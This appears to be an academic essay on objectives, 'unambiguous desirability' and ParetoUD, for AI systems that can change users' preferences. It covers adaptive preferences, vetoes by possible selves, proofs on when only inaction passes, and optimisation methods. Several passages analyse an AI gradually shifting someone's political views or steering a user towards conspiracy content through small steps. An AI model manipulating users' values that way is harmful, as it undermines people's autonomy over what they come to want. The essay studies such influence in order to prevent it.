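Economists usually measure welfare by people's own preferences, which becomes difficult if those preferences depend on what people have been given. Harsanyi's *Welfare economics of variable tastes* (1953) was an early attempt to deal with this. According to Carroll and colleagues, it based welfare on what people say they prefer rather than an outside standard, but it had to assume that a person's judgments before and after a change in taste are comparable. UD avoids that assumption.

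The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker tried to rely less on comparisons between selves. He proved a result for an economy with two goods in *Notes on endogenous change of tastes* (1971) and extended it to any number of goods in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005). He calls preferences adaptive if people value a situation more when they are used to it than when they are used to something else. People used to different situations can then each prefer their own. He doubts that anyone can compare such situations directly. Mary's health plans and the two lives open to Happy Parent fit this pattern.

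Von Weizsäcker compares situations indirectly, through what he calls improvement paths. At each moment on such a path, the person's current tastes rate the present at least as highly as the recent past, and the path ends with a definite improvement. One situation ranks above another if an improvement path leads from the second to the first. He proves that, under adaptive preferences and some further conditions, this gives a complete ranking of all the combinations of goods a person might consume. *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (von Weizsäcker, 2014) adds that sequences of improvements never run in a circle if and only if preferences are adaptive. Without adaptive preferences, a person could keep making changes that their current tastes rate as improvements and end up where they started.

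An invented example shows how this works. Nina drinks 9 cups of tea and 1 of coffee a week. She scores a week's drinks by the formula

$$s \ln(\text{cups of tea}) + (1 - s)\ln(\text{cups of coffee})$$

where s is the share of tea in the mix she is used to. Somebody offers her 2 teas and 10 coffees instead. Her tea-drinking self (s = 0.9) scores her present week at 1.98 and the offer at 0.85, so she refuses. If she were already used to the new mix (s = 1/6), she would score it at 2.03 and her old week at 0.37. A direct comparison gives no answer.

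Suppose the change comes in 70 steps. Each step takes away a tenth of a cup of tea, adds slightly more than that in coffee, and gives her time to get used to the result. The first step raises her score from 1.978 to 1.980, and every later step is also a small improvement by the tastes she has at the time. She ends up with 2 teas and 10 coffees, a week she would have refused with her original tastes. In this example, von Weizsäcker's ranking follows the total number of cups, so it ranks her final week, with 12 cups, above her first, with 10.

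The complete ranking therefore allows a long series of small changes even if the person at the start would have rejected the end result. That may be harmless with tea and coffee, but an AI could gradually lead someone into a new political outlook in the same way. UD would prevent this if the AI intended the result from the start, because the first self would judge the whole policy. But an AI that replans and resets its baseline after every step could still end up following an improvement path.

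In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) count one option as strictly better than another if the person never chooses the other when the first is available. They look at choices across different conditions, such as when the person chooses, how the choice is presented and which option is the default. If the person's choices conflict across these conditions, neither option counts as better. They call this rule the most discerning criterion that never overrules choice, and they are willing to "live with whatever ambiguity remains".

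Suppose that on Monday Alice chooses a healthy meal for Friday, but on Friday she chooses a burger. Bernheim and Rangel discuss this kind of reversal. Some people would trust the earlier choice because she made it away from temptation, while others would trust the later one because people fully appreciate a reward only in the moment. The choices alone don't show which view is right, so the two meals stay unranked. Mary's health plans stay unranked for the same reason.

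Under ParetoUD, the AI may not carry out a policy if Alice's selves disagree about whether it is better than inaction. The inaction baseline therefore determines the outcome in many of the cases that Bernheim and Rangel leave open. For example, if the AI's inaction would leave Mary on the cheap plan, the self that prefers that plan can veto the expensive one, and the reverse holds if inaction would leave her on the expensive plan.

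Bernheim and Rangel also allow an analyst to exclude some choices, such as those made when somebody has confused or manipulated the person. They warn that if a theory covered every conceivable situation without such exclusions, choices might be so inconsistent that they would be "essentially useless as a normative guide". UD faces the same problem as the number of selves grows, but it has no procedure for excluding any. A designer could add one and remove influenced Bob from Θ because his values result from manipulation. But the designer would then have to judge which selves are trustworthy, which ParetoUD was meant to avoid.

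A proposal by Green and Hojman is even closer to UD. It treats inconsistent choices as compromises among several sets of preferences that a person holds at once, and it judges welfare by whether those sets agree. Bernheim and Rangel object that the proposal doesn't generally match standard welfare analysis even when people choose consistently.

### When every self agrees on a mistake

Agreement would be poor evidence that a policy is good if all the selves had adjusted to the same bad situation. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed this kind of adjustment as "sour grapes", after the fable of the fox that decides it never wanted the grapes it can't reach. In Elster's account, people form adaptive preferences unintentionally, by losing interest in what they can't have. Von Weizsäcker sees a close relation between Elster's idea and his own, but he uses adaptation as a foundation for measuring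 welfare, whereas sour grapes are usually a reason to distrust what people say they want.

In a hypothetical case, Rosa grew up in a place where girls had no chance of studying, and she no longer wants to. Her assistant can either fill her free hours with a more efficient housework routine or do nothing. If every self she could become prefers the routine and sees no value in studying, then the routine has UD, and doing nothing is not even Pareto efficient.

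The result depends partly on what the assistant can do. If it could also show Rosa an evening course that might awaken an interest in studying, then a studious Rosa would be reachable, and she might veto the routine. The present Rosa can veto the course if she finds it even slightly unpleasant and sees no benefit to make up for that. If she is indifferent to it, the course can pass. If both veto, the assistant does nothing. Including more possible selves makes a shared mistake more likely to be challenged, but it also makes inaction more likely.

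Adaptation can also keep the selves from ever agreeing to leave the baseline, if each grows fond of its own circumstances, as with Mary's plans. So UD can be too easy to satisfy when the selves have all adapted to the same situation, and too hard when they have adapted to different ones.

Mistakes about facts are easier to deal with than mistaken values, because the AI uses its own forecasts to calculate each self's expected total. If all of Rosa's selves care about her health and wrongly believe that a herbal remedy will improve it, the AI can correct for the mistake in its forecast. This won't work if the selves assign a high reward to taking the remedy itself. Since beliefs are hard to separate from preferences, some errors of fact would probably end up in the reward functions.

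A defender of UD can reply that it guarantees only that no self would expect to do better without the AI, not that the selves want the right things. To protect Rosa from a preference that all her selves share, somebody would have to overrule them all. Thaler and Sunstein were mostly willing to correct people's choice of means but not their ends, and Bernheim and Rangel's criterion never overrules choice.

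This is a good reason not to let an assistant decide that Rosa ought to want an education, but a weaker reason to treat her agreement as decisive. Inaction leaves in place the circumstances that lowered her expectations, so being better than inaction is a low standard. Her agreement would mean more if at least one of her selves had known a real alternative.

### When one self objects to something good

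The opposite complaint is that unanimity blocks changes most people would welcome. A pupil who hates algebra may come to enjoy it, and a smoker may be grateful to have given up. If one of their selves objects to the whole process, the AI may not help under UD.

Some of these cases are easier than they look. Sunstein describes Ted, a smoker who wishes he had never started. Graphic images on cigarette packets upset him so much that he quits, and he is glad. Ted wanted to quit beforehand and approves afterwards, so the nudge passes if we ask him only at those two times. UD also requires agreement from Ted while he is craving a cigarette. But he is judging the whole period, and wanting a cigarette now doesn't necessarily mean wanting to remain a smoker. Suppose that during the craving he values the cigarettes he would give up at 40 points and the health he would gain at 60. Quitting leaves him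 20 points better off, so he accepts the help. If he values the health at only 30, quitting leaves him 10 points worse off, so he vetoes it.

Sunstein offers some evidence that people know they need help of this kind. He asked about 200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, whether they had any self-control issue. Of these, 70% said they did, 22% disagreed and the rest were neutral. The survey was small, and its question began with the statement that many people believe they have such an issue, which may have encouraged respondents to agree. Sunstein also didn't ask people during a craving whether they would accept help, which matters because UD gives those selves a veto too.

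Education is harder to defend in this way, because pupils often can't appreciate a subject until they have learned it. A bored pupil may give every lesson a negative score and the later understanding a score of zero. Similarly, in Happy Parent, the earlier self's loss of 4 blocks the later self's gain of 124. Without a common scale, nobody can strictly say that 124 outweighs 4, but many people would think it wrong for the bored pupil to be able to veto the lessons.

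The reply is that anyone who ignores the bored pupil's objection needs a way to distinguish the pupil from natural Bob. Both object to a change that they would later approve of, and a recruiter for a conspiracy theory could also call the process an education. We can tell the cases apart because we know that algebra is true and useful and the conspiracy theory is false. An AI that acted on such knowledge would rely on a judgment about which values are worth having. UD prevents the AI from relying on that judgment, but it also rules out some good changes.

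UD also limits only what the AI does. Parents and teachers can still insist on algebra, and they are accountable for that in ways an assistant isn't. Pettigrew similarly argues that if saving for retirement or eating healthily is properly a public matter, the state should enforce it through legislation rather than nudges. On that view, people who think a child should study against the child's will ought to make that decision openly rather than leave it to a tutoring program that influences the child's preferences.

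This reply is least convincing when the person has already said which of their selves to ignore. Alice told her assistant in advance to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant could respect that instruction without its own theory of the good life, just by giving more authority to the self who issued it than to the self who wants to cancel it. UD gives them equal vetoes. Letting reward functions score changes from one self to another might help Charlie, but it wouldn't settle Alice's case. Her later self could give her change of mind a high score, and a designer would still have to decide whose approval counted.

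## Mathematical results on when only inaction passes

Giving every self a veto protects Bob, but it can leave an AI with nothing useful it is allowed to do. Carroll and colleagues call this conservatism ParetoUD's main downside. They write that inaction may be the only policy with UD in many domains, and that the AI can do more only where disagreement among the selves is in some sense "limited". They don't say how limited it must be, but their definitions imply an exact answer for a model with finitely many states, actions, steps and selves.

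### Weights that make inaction the best policy

Suppose someone gives each self a weight greater than zero and scores every policy by the weighted sum of its gains. Inaction scores zero. If the AI can choose at random between policies, ParetoUD allows nothing better than inaction exactly when some choice of positive weights gives every policy a score of zero or less:

$$\sum_{\theta} w_\theta\, G_\theta(\pi) \le 0 \ \text{ for every } \pi, \quad \text{with } w_\theta > 0 \text{ for every } \theta$$

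"Better than inaction" means here that no self loses and at least one gains.

Half of the proof is short. Suppose that such weights exist and that some policy is better than inaction. That policy's gains are all zero or more and at least one is positive, so their weighted sum is positive. This contradicts the condition, so no policy is better than inaction.

The other half uses geometry. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its gains for each self, so inaction is at the origin. The achievable points form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. The AI can toss a coin at the start to choose between two policies, and each self's expected gain is then an average of its gains from the two. A finite model has finitely many non-random policies, so the set has flat sides and corners, like a polygon.

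Now suppose that no policy is better than inaction. The positive multiples of all the points in the achievable set form a cone, K, with its tip at the origin. Multiplying a point by a positive number doesn't change the sign of any gain, so K also contains no point that is better than inaction. Let T be the set of points whose coordinates are all zero or more and add up to 1. With two selves, T is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). K and T are both convex, they don't meet, and T is bounded, so a flat surface fits between them. This means there are weights w and a number c such that the weighted sum of a point's coordinates is greater than c everywhere in T and at most c everywhere in K.

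These numbers are the weights we need. The origin is in K and has a weighted sum of zero, so c is at least zero. T has a corner for each self, where that self's coordinate is 1 and the others are 0. The weighted sum at that corner is that self's weight, so every weight is greater than c and therefore positive. If any point in K had a positive weighted sum, a large enough multiple of it would have a sum above c, which is impossible. Every policy therefore scores zero or less.

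Without flat sides, inaction can be the only option that passes even though no set of all-positive weights makes it best. Suppose an assistant could nudge someone with any strength x between 0 and 1, giving one self a gain of x and another a loss of x². Every nudge would hurt the second self, so only inaction passes. But if the first self has any positive weight, a weak enough nudge scores above zero, because x² shrinks faster than x. Inaction is best only if the first self gets zero weight.

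Even where the condition holds, ParetoUD allows both inaction and any other policy whose gain is exactly zero for every self, and such a policy could still change the person. A designer who wants inaction in these cases has to add a tie-break that selects it.

### Bob, Taylor and Maya

Each time the AI shows Bob conspiracy content instead of doing nothing, natural Bob loses 110 and influenced Bob gains 200. If natural Bob has weight w and influenced Bob has weight 1 − w, each showing adds

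$$-110w + 200(1 - w) = 200 - 310w$$

to the score. This is zero or less once w reaches 200/310, or about 0.65. Suitable weights therefore exist, and only inaction passes, whatever the horizon and however the AI might randomise.

The weights depend on the scale of each self's reward function, so they don't measure how much each self matters. If natural Bob used a scale ten times as large, a weight of about 0.15 would be enough. Rescaling changes which weights work, but it doesn't affect whether working weights exist.

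For Taylor there are no such weights, because both careers give every self a positive gain.

Taylor's case also refutes Kanwal and Tran's claim that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD because it leaves the reward function unchanged. They conclude from this claim that "robustness alone collapses alignment into triviality". But inaction isn't Pareto efficient in Taylor's case, so it fails ParetoUD there. Their reason is wrong too, because inaction has UD even when the person changes, as influenced Bob does when the AI leaves him alone. Taylor's case doesn't refute their prediction that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, which the weights can be used to check case by case.

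Maya's piano and running courses show why the condition needs randomised policies. Each course raises one self's reward by 3 and lowers the other's by 1, so neither passes alone. But no weights make inaction best, because the piano course scores zero or less only if musical Maya has at most a quarter of the weight, and the running course only if she has at least three quarters. Some mixture of the two courses must therefore pass, such as choosing between them by coin toss.

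If each course gave the other self a loss of 4 instead of 1, both courses would score below zero under equal weights, so no mixture would pass. For two selves and two options that each favour a different self, some mixture is better than inaction exactly when the product of the two gains is greater than the product of the two losses. In Maya's original case the products are 9 and 1, and with the larger losses they are 9 and 16.

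### How the chance of agreement falls as selves multiply

The chance of finding a compromise falls as the number of selves grows, because the compromise has to satisfy all of them at once. A theorem from geometry gives a rough idea of how quickly it falls. Applying the theorem to selves is an illustration that doesn't come from the mathematical papers or from Carroll and colleagues.

In a simple example, an AI adjusts a news feed whose present mix of stories is the baseline. The AI can raise or lower the shares of politics, sport and local news, and science fills the rest, so it can adjust the feed in three independent directions. Each self assigns a number to each direction, equal to its gain from one more percentage point of that kind of story. A change pleases a self if the self's total gain from it is positive.

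Wendel (1962), in *A Problem in Geometric Probability*, worked out the chance that n random points in a space of d dimensions all lie on the same side of some flat surface through the centre. If each self's numbers are the coordinates of a point, this is the chance that some change pleases every self. Suppose that the selves' numbers are independent and that each set of numbers is as likely as its exact opposite. The chance is then

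$$P(n, d) = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \binom{n-1}{k}$$

The reason is easiest to see with two directions. Each self is indifferent to changes along one line through the baseline, likes changes on one side of it, and dislikes changes on the other. The n lines divide the plane into 2n sectors, each of which pleases a different combination of selves. There are 2ⁿ conceivable combinations, and by symmetry each is equally likely to have a sector. The chance that one sector pleases every self is therefore 2n/2ⁿ, which is 75% for three selves.

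With three or more directions, the lines become planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and the number of regions is twice the sum in the formula. *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls* (2026) proves that the count is the same however the planes are tilted, apart from exceptional arrangements such as three planes that share a line. The formula gives these chances that some change pleases every self:

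| Free directions | 6 selves | 10 selves | 20 selves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.2% | 0.0002% |
| 3 | 50% | 9% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 97% | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Some change always pleases everybody if there are no more selves than directions. The chance that such a change exists is exactly 50% when there are twice as many selves as directions, a threshold that *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (2021) also reports. *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) rewrites the formula for n selves and d directions as the chance of at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin, which explains the threshold. If n is 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, so exactly one of heads and tails comes up fewer than d times, and each is equally likely to do so.

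With 100 directions, the chance of agreement is about 93% for 180 selves and 9% for 220. *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023) shows that the width of this transition from likely agreement to likely deadlock, measured in selves per direction, shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of directions.

### Similar selves and one-way choices

Wendel's formula can hold even when the selves' tastes aren't fully independent. *Absorption probabilities of random walks without symmetry or general position* (2026) points out that Wendel's own version requires only that reversing any one self's tastes leaves the probabilities unchanged. All of Alice's selves could therefore care more about politics than about sport, and the formula would still hold if each self was equally likely to want more politics or less, whatever the others wanted.

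*The minimum neighborliness of a random polytope* (2023) states that the theorem also requires a self's numbers to have zero chance of falling on any given plane through the centre. Whole-number ratings would break this condition. But *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* proves that the error shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows for a broad class of symmetric scores, including discrete ones.

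The most important assumption is that the selves' likes and dislikes are unrelated, which is implausible for the selves of one person. Tired Alice and rested Alice probably both want to avoid fraud. Suppose there is only one direction, and each of ten selves has a 90% chance of sharing Alice's underlying view of it. The chance that all ten agree is then 0.9¹⁰ + 0.1¹⁰, or about 35%, compared with 0.2% in the table. Selves with the same tastes count only once, so ten selves with three distinct sets of tastes count as three. With three directions, some change would then always please them all.

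When selves are similar, it takes more of them to make agreement unlikely, but it still becomes unlikely eventually. In the same example with 50 selves, the chance of agreement is only about 0.5%. Extra directions don't help when two selves want exactly opposite things, as Bob's do, because any change that pleases one displeases the other.

The baseline's position within the range of what the AI can do also matters. The news feed can show more sport or less, so its baseline is in the middle. For most assistants, inaction is at the edge. An assistant that sends no reminders can't send fewer, and an AI choosing at random among several ways to help can't give any of them a probability below zero.

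Each one-way direction acts like an additional self that objects to every move in the impossible direction. If each self is as likely to like as to dislike each kind of help, regardless of what it or any other self thinks of the rest, the same counting argument gives Wendel's formula with n + d in place of n, where n is the number of selves and d is the number of kinds of help. With three kinds of help, the chance that something other than inaction passes falls from 50% to 14% for six selves and from 9% to 2% for ten. This chance is now 50% when there are as many selves as kinds of help, instead of twice as many.

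### More persuasive AI, more vetoes

The number of reachable selves depends on what the AI can do. A more persuasive AI can turn a person into a larger number of different selves, and each of them gets a veto, even if its chance of occurring is one in a billion.

Suppose an assistant can manage Bob's calendar but cannot change Bob. He gains 5 points each time it does so. He has only one possible self, so under ParetoUD the assistant should help. After an upgrade, the assistant could also convince him that any help from an AI is dangerous. This suspicious Bob would lose 3 points each time the assistant managed his calendar, and at least as many from any other action it could take. The assistant must now do nothing, even though Bob hasn't changed and nobody intends to change him. An AI that could convince people of almost anything could produce a self like this in almost any domain.

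The result can be stranger if the manipulated self also wants something. Suppose the upgraded assistant can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist instead. Influenced Bob loses 3 points each time the assistant manages the calendar, but he gains 200 from each piece of conspiracy content, which costs natural Bob 110. Over 50 steps, calendar help alone gives natural Bob 250 and influenced Bob −150, so it fails UD. If the assistant replaces one step of calendar help with one piece of conspiracy content, the gains are

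$$49 \times 5 - 110 = 135 \quad \text{and} \quad 49 \times (-3) + 200 = 53$$

This policy passes and is Pareto efficient. The same is true of the policy with two pieces of content, but three would be too many for natural Bob. Every policy that satisfies ParetoUD here includes at least some chance of conspiracy content. ParetoUD kept that content away from Bob in his original case, but here the AI has to at least risk showing it to him to compensate a self that exists only because the AI could create it.

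More capable systems also have more ways to help, so agreement is easier to find. Under the one-way version of Wendel's formula, the outcome depends on whether the number of abilities or the number of reachable selves grows faster. If the two numbers stayed equal, the chance of agreement would stay at 50%. If there were always twice as many reachable selves as abilities, the chance would be 14% with three abilities and 3% with ten.

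A designer could respond by removing the AI's power to persuade. The selves that depended on that persuasion would no longer be reachable, so nobody would have to judge whether their values were legitimate. This might work for a program that only books appointments. It is much harder for a chatbot, because any conversation might change someone's mind, and a self counts as reachable however unlikely that change is.

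### When an algorithm can help every type of user

Helping everybody at once is easier when people share some goals and make mistakes in pursuing them. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, study an algorithm that shortens a list of options for several types of user. Users choose from the shortened list but sometimes misjudge which option they would like best. The algorithm achieves "uplift" if every type does better on average with it than alone. This is a strict version of UD, with types of user in place of selves and unaided choice in place of inaction.

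In their example, Alice chooses among three routes. She picks the best one 90% of the time and otherwise picks the second-best by mistake. A map app that shows her only the best and the worst raises her success rate to 100%, because she never confuses those two. The same list would hurt a user who prefers the omitted route.

Song and colleagues prove that users gain if the algorithm agrees with them about the few items they value, even if it disagrees about the worthless ones. This result assumes that the algorithm is as accurate as the users and shows more than one item but not all of them. They also consider the case where each user values a single item. If the algorithm can show everyone's favourites and still leave out at least one other item, showing exactly those favourites helps every type, because omitting an item that nobody wants removes a possible mistake without removing anything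 a user values.

When a list is too short to hold every type of user's favourite, randomness can sometimes help, as it did for Maya. Song and colleagues prove that a less accurate algorithm can achieve uplift in some settings where a more accurate one fails. In an invented example, three types of user have different favourites among 100 films, and the list has room for two. Alone, users find their favourite 5% of the time, but they pick it 80% of the time from a list of two that includes it. Any fixed list leaves at least one type with no chance. If the algorithm rotates through the three pairs of favourites, every type succeeds 2/3 × 80% = 53% of the time, compared with 5% alone. Such a solution doesn't always exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for all large cases.

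When everyone can gain, requiring that they do may lower average utility only slightly. In one set of simulations with six items, the largest drop in the best achievable average utility was from 0.989 to 0.954.

Song and colleagues also used a survey in which about 5,000 people ranked kinds of sushi. They considered menus of three kinds chosen from five and simulated the diners' mistakes. Beyond a certain level of accuracy, every menu they compared helped a smaller share of diners as accuracy rose. People who already choose well gain less from a short menu and lose more when it omits their favourite.

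The algorithm in this model doesn't change what users value, so it can't create new selves with new vetoes. By analogy, ParetoUD should allow an AI the most options when it helps people avoid mistakes about things all their selves care about, for example by finding them a cheaper ticket for the same train. It should allow the fewest options in products meant to change people, such as therapy chatbots.

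### The case for doing nothing

An objective hasn't necessarily failed if it only permits an AI to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system can't take any unambiguously good actions, its designers should ask whether to build it at all. This seems right for the conspiracy feed. If every use of a product would be worse than not having it by the standards of someone the user could become, its makers should have to justify it.

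Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study agents that pursue a fixed objective based on outcomes, when that objective only approximates what the designer wants. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, because causing a catastrophe takes great competence. In one of their examples, a utility company acquires a superintelligent coding agent to maintain its energy grid's software, and if the agent does nothing, the company keeps the grid it already has.

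Their argument concerns errors in the objective, whereas the deadlocks above arise even if the AI knows every reward function perfectly. In practice the AI would have to estimate the reward functions, and doing nothing would keep it from causing damage by optimizing a mistaken estimate.

This defence works best before people depend on the system. Once the company has dismissed the engineers who ran the grid, an idle agent could cause a blackout. The defence is also weak where the status quo is bad, as it was for Rosa, who had never had a chance to study. And it doesn't justify refusing to manage Bob's calendar because of a suspicious version of Bob that only the assistant could create.

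A designer can tell these cases apart by finding which selves cause the deadlock. Carathéodory's theorem implies that if the selves are deadlocked and there are d free directions, some group of at most d + 1 selves is enough to block every change. With three kinds of help, the designer needs to examine at most four selves. If they are all ordinary moods of Alice's, their objections are a serious reason not to build the assistant. If one of them could arise only through manipulation, the designer has a reason to limit what the assistant can do to her. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their model, limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents a catastrophe and produces valuable results.

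## The cost of computing and learning the objective

A designer can use an objective only if some method can find policies that satisfy it. Carroll and colleagues mostly set this question aside, since their main aim was to describe the problem clearly, not to develop efficient algorithms. They write that standard methods can optimise most of the eight objectives they compare, and that the hardest may be ParetoUD and final reward, which scores everything by the person's last self. They add that people may not want to use either in practice, because final reward gives the AI the most reason to influence people and ParetoUD is too conservative.

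When the model is small and fully known, finding a ParetoUD policy is an ordinary problem with several objectives, because each self that judges a policy uses one fixed reward function throughout. The ParetoUD formula is harder to optimize directly. It adds up terms that are either 0 or 1, so a small improvement to a policy usually leaves the score unchanged, which gives a learning algorithm no direction for improvement. Checking the term for Pareto efficiency also requires searching through all the other policies. But most of the difficulty in finding a ParetoUD policy comes from large models and from having to learn them.

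### A linear program for small models

A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknown quantities, subject to constraints on other weighted sums of those quantities. Standard software can solve very large linear programs.

To write ParetoUD in this form, call the state of the world, s, and the person's current self, φ, together a situation. For each step t, let μₜ(s, φ, a) be the probability that the person is in that situation and the AI takes action a. The expected total for a judging self θ is then

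$$EU_\theta(\mu) = \sum_{t}\sum_{s,\varphi,a} \mu_t(s,\varphi,a)\; r_\theta(s,\varphi,a)$$

where r is the average reward that θ gives to that action in that situation. The judge θ stays the same throughout the sum, although φ changes. With a positive weight w for each self, the linear program is

$$\max_{\mu} \sum_\theta w_\theta\, EU_\theta(\mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad EU_\theta(\mu) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \ \text{ for every } \theta$$

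Further conditions keep the probabilities consistent. They can't be negative, they must match the starting situation at the first step, and after that the chance of being in a situation must equal the chance of arriving there:

$$\sum_a \mu_{t+1}(s',\varphi',a) = \sum_{s,\varphi,a} \mathcal{T}(s',\varphi' \mid s,\varphi,a)\; \mu_t(s,\varphi,a)$$

In each situation, the resulting policy takes each action in proportion to its μ.

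Bob's case reduces to three unknowns, the chances q₀, q₁ and q₂ of showing him conspiracy content at each of three steps. Natural Bob's gain is −110(q₀ + q₁ + q₂). His veto requires this to be zero or more, so all three chances must be zero.

Any solution satisfies ParetoUD, for the same reason that the policy with UD and the largest total gain does. If weights are used, the argument also requires every weight to be positive. As Lee, Cho and Park (2026) point out in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, an objective with zero weight may be left unimproved even when raising it would not lower the others.

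### Why the AI may have to randomise

The solution may involve chance, like Maya's coin toss between a piano course and a running course. Forbidding randomness rules out some ways to help and makes the solution much harder to compute.

Suppose an assistant can do three favours for Alice's evening self, worth 3, 5 and 6 points to that self. Each takes the same number of points from her morning self. The assistant can also do one favour that gives her morning self 7.25 points and takes 6.75 from her evening self. Both selves accept a plan that includes this favour only if the evening favours add up to between 6.75 and 7.25 points. No combination of 3, 5 and 6 does, so without randomness the assistant can't do any favours that both selves accept. With randomness, it can do the morning favour and the 3-point favour for certain, and the 5-point favour with a probability of 80%. The evening favours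 are then worth 7 points on average, and each self gains an average of 0.25 points.

The combinations of three evening favours can be checked by hand, but 100 favours have about 10³⁰ combinations. Deciding whether any of them hits a target is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. The linear program avoids this search because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1. It also needs little randomness, because some solution always randomises at no more points in the plan than there are selves.

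### How the weights share out the gains

The vetoes leave the weights unspecified, even though the weights determine who benefits. If Maya has time for only one course, the linear program sets the probability of the piano course. When musical Maya has 51% of the weight, that probability is 3/4, the highest that athletic Maya's veto allows, and musical Maya gets all of the expected gain. When athletic Maya has 51%, she gets all of it instead.

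A tiny change in the weights can therefore move the whole benefit from one self to another. Maximising the product of the gains, the tie-break that doesn't depend on scale, gives a fair coin toss in this case. This maximisation is no longer a linear program, but it is still a convex problem that standard software can solve.

### What grows with the number of selves

Each self's veto adds only one constraint to the linear program. But the person can be any of the selves at each step, so the number of unknowns grows in proportion to the number of selves. A model with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 50 steps has 500,000 unknowns with one self and 50 million with 100 selves.

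A realistic assistant would face too many situations to list, so it would have to learn approximate values from experience. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a separate estimate of future reward for each objective that needs one. With this approach, ParetoUD would need one estimate for each self.

These estimates depend on judgments that ordinary feedback doesn't supply. Carroll and colleagues point out that if people rate events only as they happen, the system never learns how their other selves would have rated the same events. In a table with a row for each judging self and a column for each self the person might be at the time, clicks and thumbs-up ratings fill only the squares where the two are the same. With 100 selves, that is 100 of the 10,000 squares. ParetoUD also needs the other squares, because natural Bob also judges the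 steps at which Bob is influenced.

If there are too many selves to list, a designer could start with a few, solve the problem for them, search for another self that objects to the solution, add it, and repeat until the search finds none. The final policy has UD only if no objector was missed. That would be very hard to ensure for a chatbot, whose users could come to have almost any combination of moods and beliefs.

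### Methods that enforce a floor

Three years before ParetoUD, *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) presented methods for a very similar problem. They maximise a weighted sum of objectives while requiring that the new policy is very probably no worse than an existing baseline policy on any of them. They need records of the baseline policy in use, but not the true model. The main method solves a small linear program in each state. It keeps the policy close to the baseline where data are sparse, and it rejects any choice of action probabilities that lowers an objective's estimated value.

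They tested their methods on 100 random grids in which an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding pits, and they allowed a 10% chance of doing worse than the baseline at either one. The methods stayed below this limit, but maximising the weighted sum without vetoes often exceeded it, however much data was available. The formal guarantee for the main method is less reassuring than these results. It permits a loss that depends on a tuning parameter, and even at the smallest setting in the grid tests, the permitted loss is as large as the highest value any policy could achieve.

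Satija and colleagues also used the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis. One objective rewarded survival, and the other penalised treatments that doctors rarely gave. They estimated the following scores from the records, without treating any patients:

| Policy | Survival score | Rare-treatment penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| All weight on survival, no vetoes | 97.7 | 27.6 |
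| All weight on survival, with vetoes | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Equal weights, with vetoes | 86.8 | 2.5 |

The vetoes worked, since both policies that had them did better than the doctors on both objectives. But an exact search for the highest survival score would not have produced the policy in the third row, because the policy in the fourth row passes the same vetoes and has a much higher survival score. The method enforced the floor but did not reach Pareto efficiency, and Satija and colleagues don't claim that its solutions are optimal.

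Checking every state separately also rules out plans that pass only when judged as a whole. When Maya has time for both courses, taking both gives each self a gain of 2. Under a state-by-state rule, the AI can toss a coin to choose the first course, but it must then stop because the second course would make one self worse off from that point on, so each self expects to gain only 1. However, the rule leaves the AI no reason to abandon its plan halfway, which was the danger when it planned again after the first course.

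Two features make the method hard to use for ParetoUD. The baseline policy has to be the one that produced the data, and if the baseline is inaction, the data contain no examples of the AI acting. The computation needed to estimate values also rises in proportion to the number of objectives and to the cube of the number of states. Adding selves increases both numbers, and doubling both would multiply the computation by 16.

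*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) avoids the first problem by using data from a randomised experiment, so the baseline can be any policy. It looks for the policy that most improves one outcome without harming others. Testing a policy on the same data used to choose it is usually misleading, because the policy may have looked good by luck. *SNPL* therefore adds random noise when choosing a shortlist of policies, so that no single person's data can affect the shortlist much. It can then test the shortlist on the full data with only a modest correction.

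Their experiment used 2,949 candidate policies for a technology company's text messages. They required that user retention not fall and that costs rise by no more than 50%. Compared with standard approaches, their method raised the rate of finding an acceptable policy by up to 300%. If no policy passes, the method returns the baseline. But it covers only one-step decisions, in which the AI's earlier actions don't affect the people it meets later. To use it for ParetoUD, somebody would have to try each action on people before knowing whether any of those people's selves object.

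### Methods that mainly seek efficiency

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a reward while keeping other totals within set limits. A common technique adds a penalty for breaking each limit, raising the penalty when the system breaks the limit and lowering it when the system stays within it. Agnihotri (2025) writes in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* that such methods often enforce the limits only weakly or swing back and forth. Maya's case suggests one reason for the swings. A small change in the penalties can switch the best policy from always choosing piano to always choosing running, although the acceptable policies lie in between.

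Agnihotri also presents a method for language models called MOPO, which maximises one objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. A designer could reproduce the vetoes by setting each threshold to that objective's total if the AI did nothing, but the method doesn't require this.

Other recent methods for language models have no floor, meaning they don't require the model to do at least as well as a baseline on every criterion. Lee and colleagues compare the objectives of seven kinds of method, including their own, and none has a floor. Their method trains a single model that takes the desired weights in its prompt, for example 80% harmless and 20% helpful. During training, an adversary keeps shifting the training examples towards the weights on which the model currently does worst. Training took 8.95 hours of GPU time, less than half the time of the fastest alternative.

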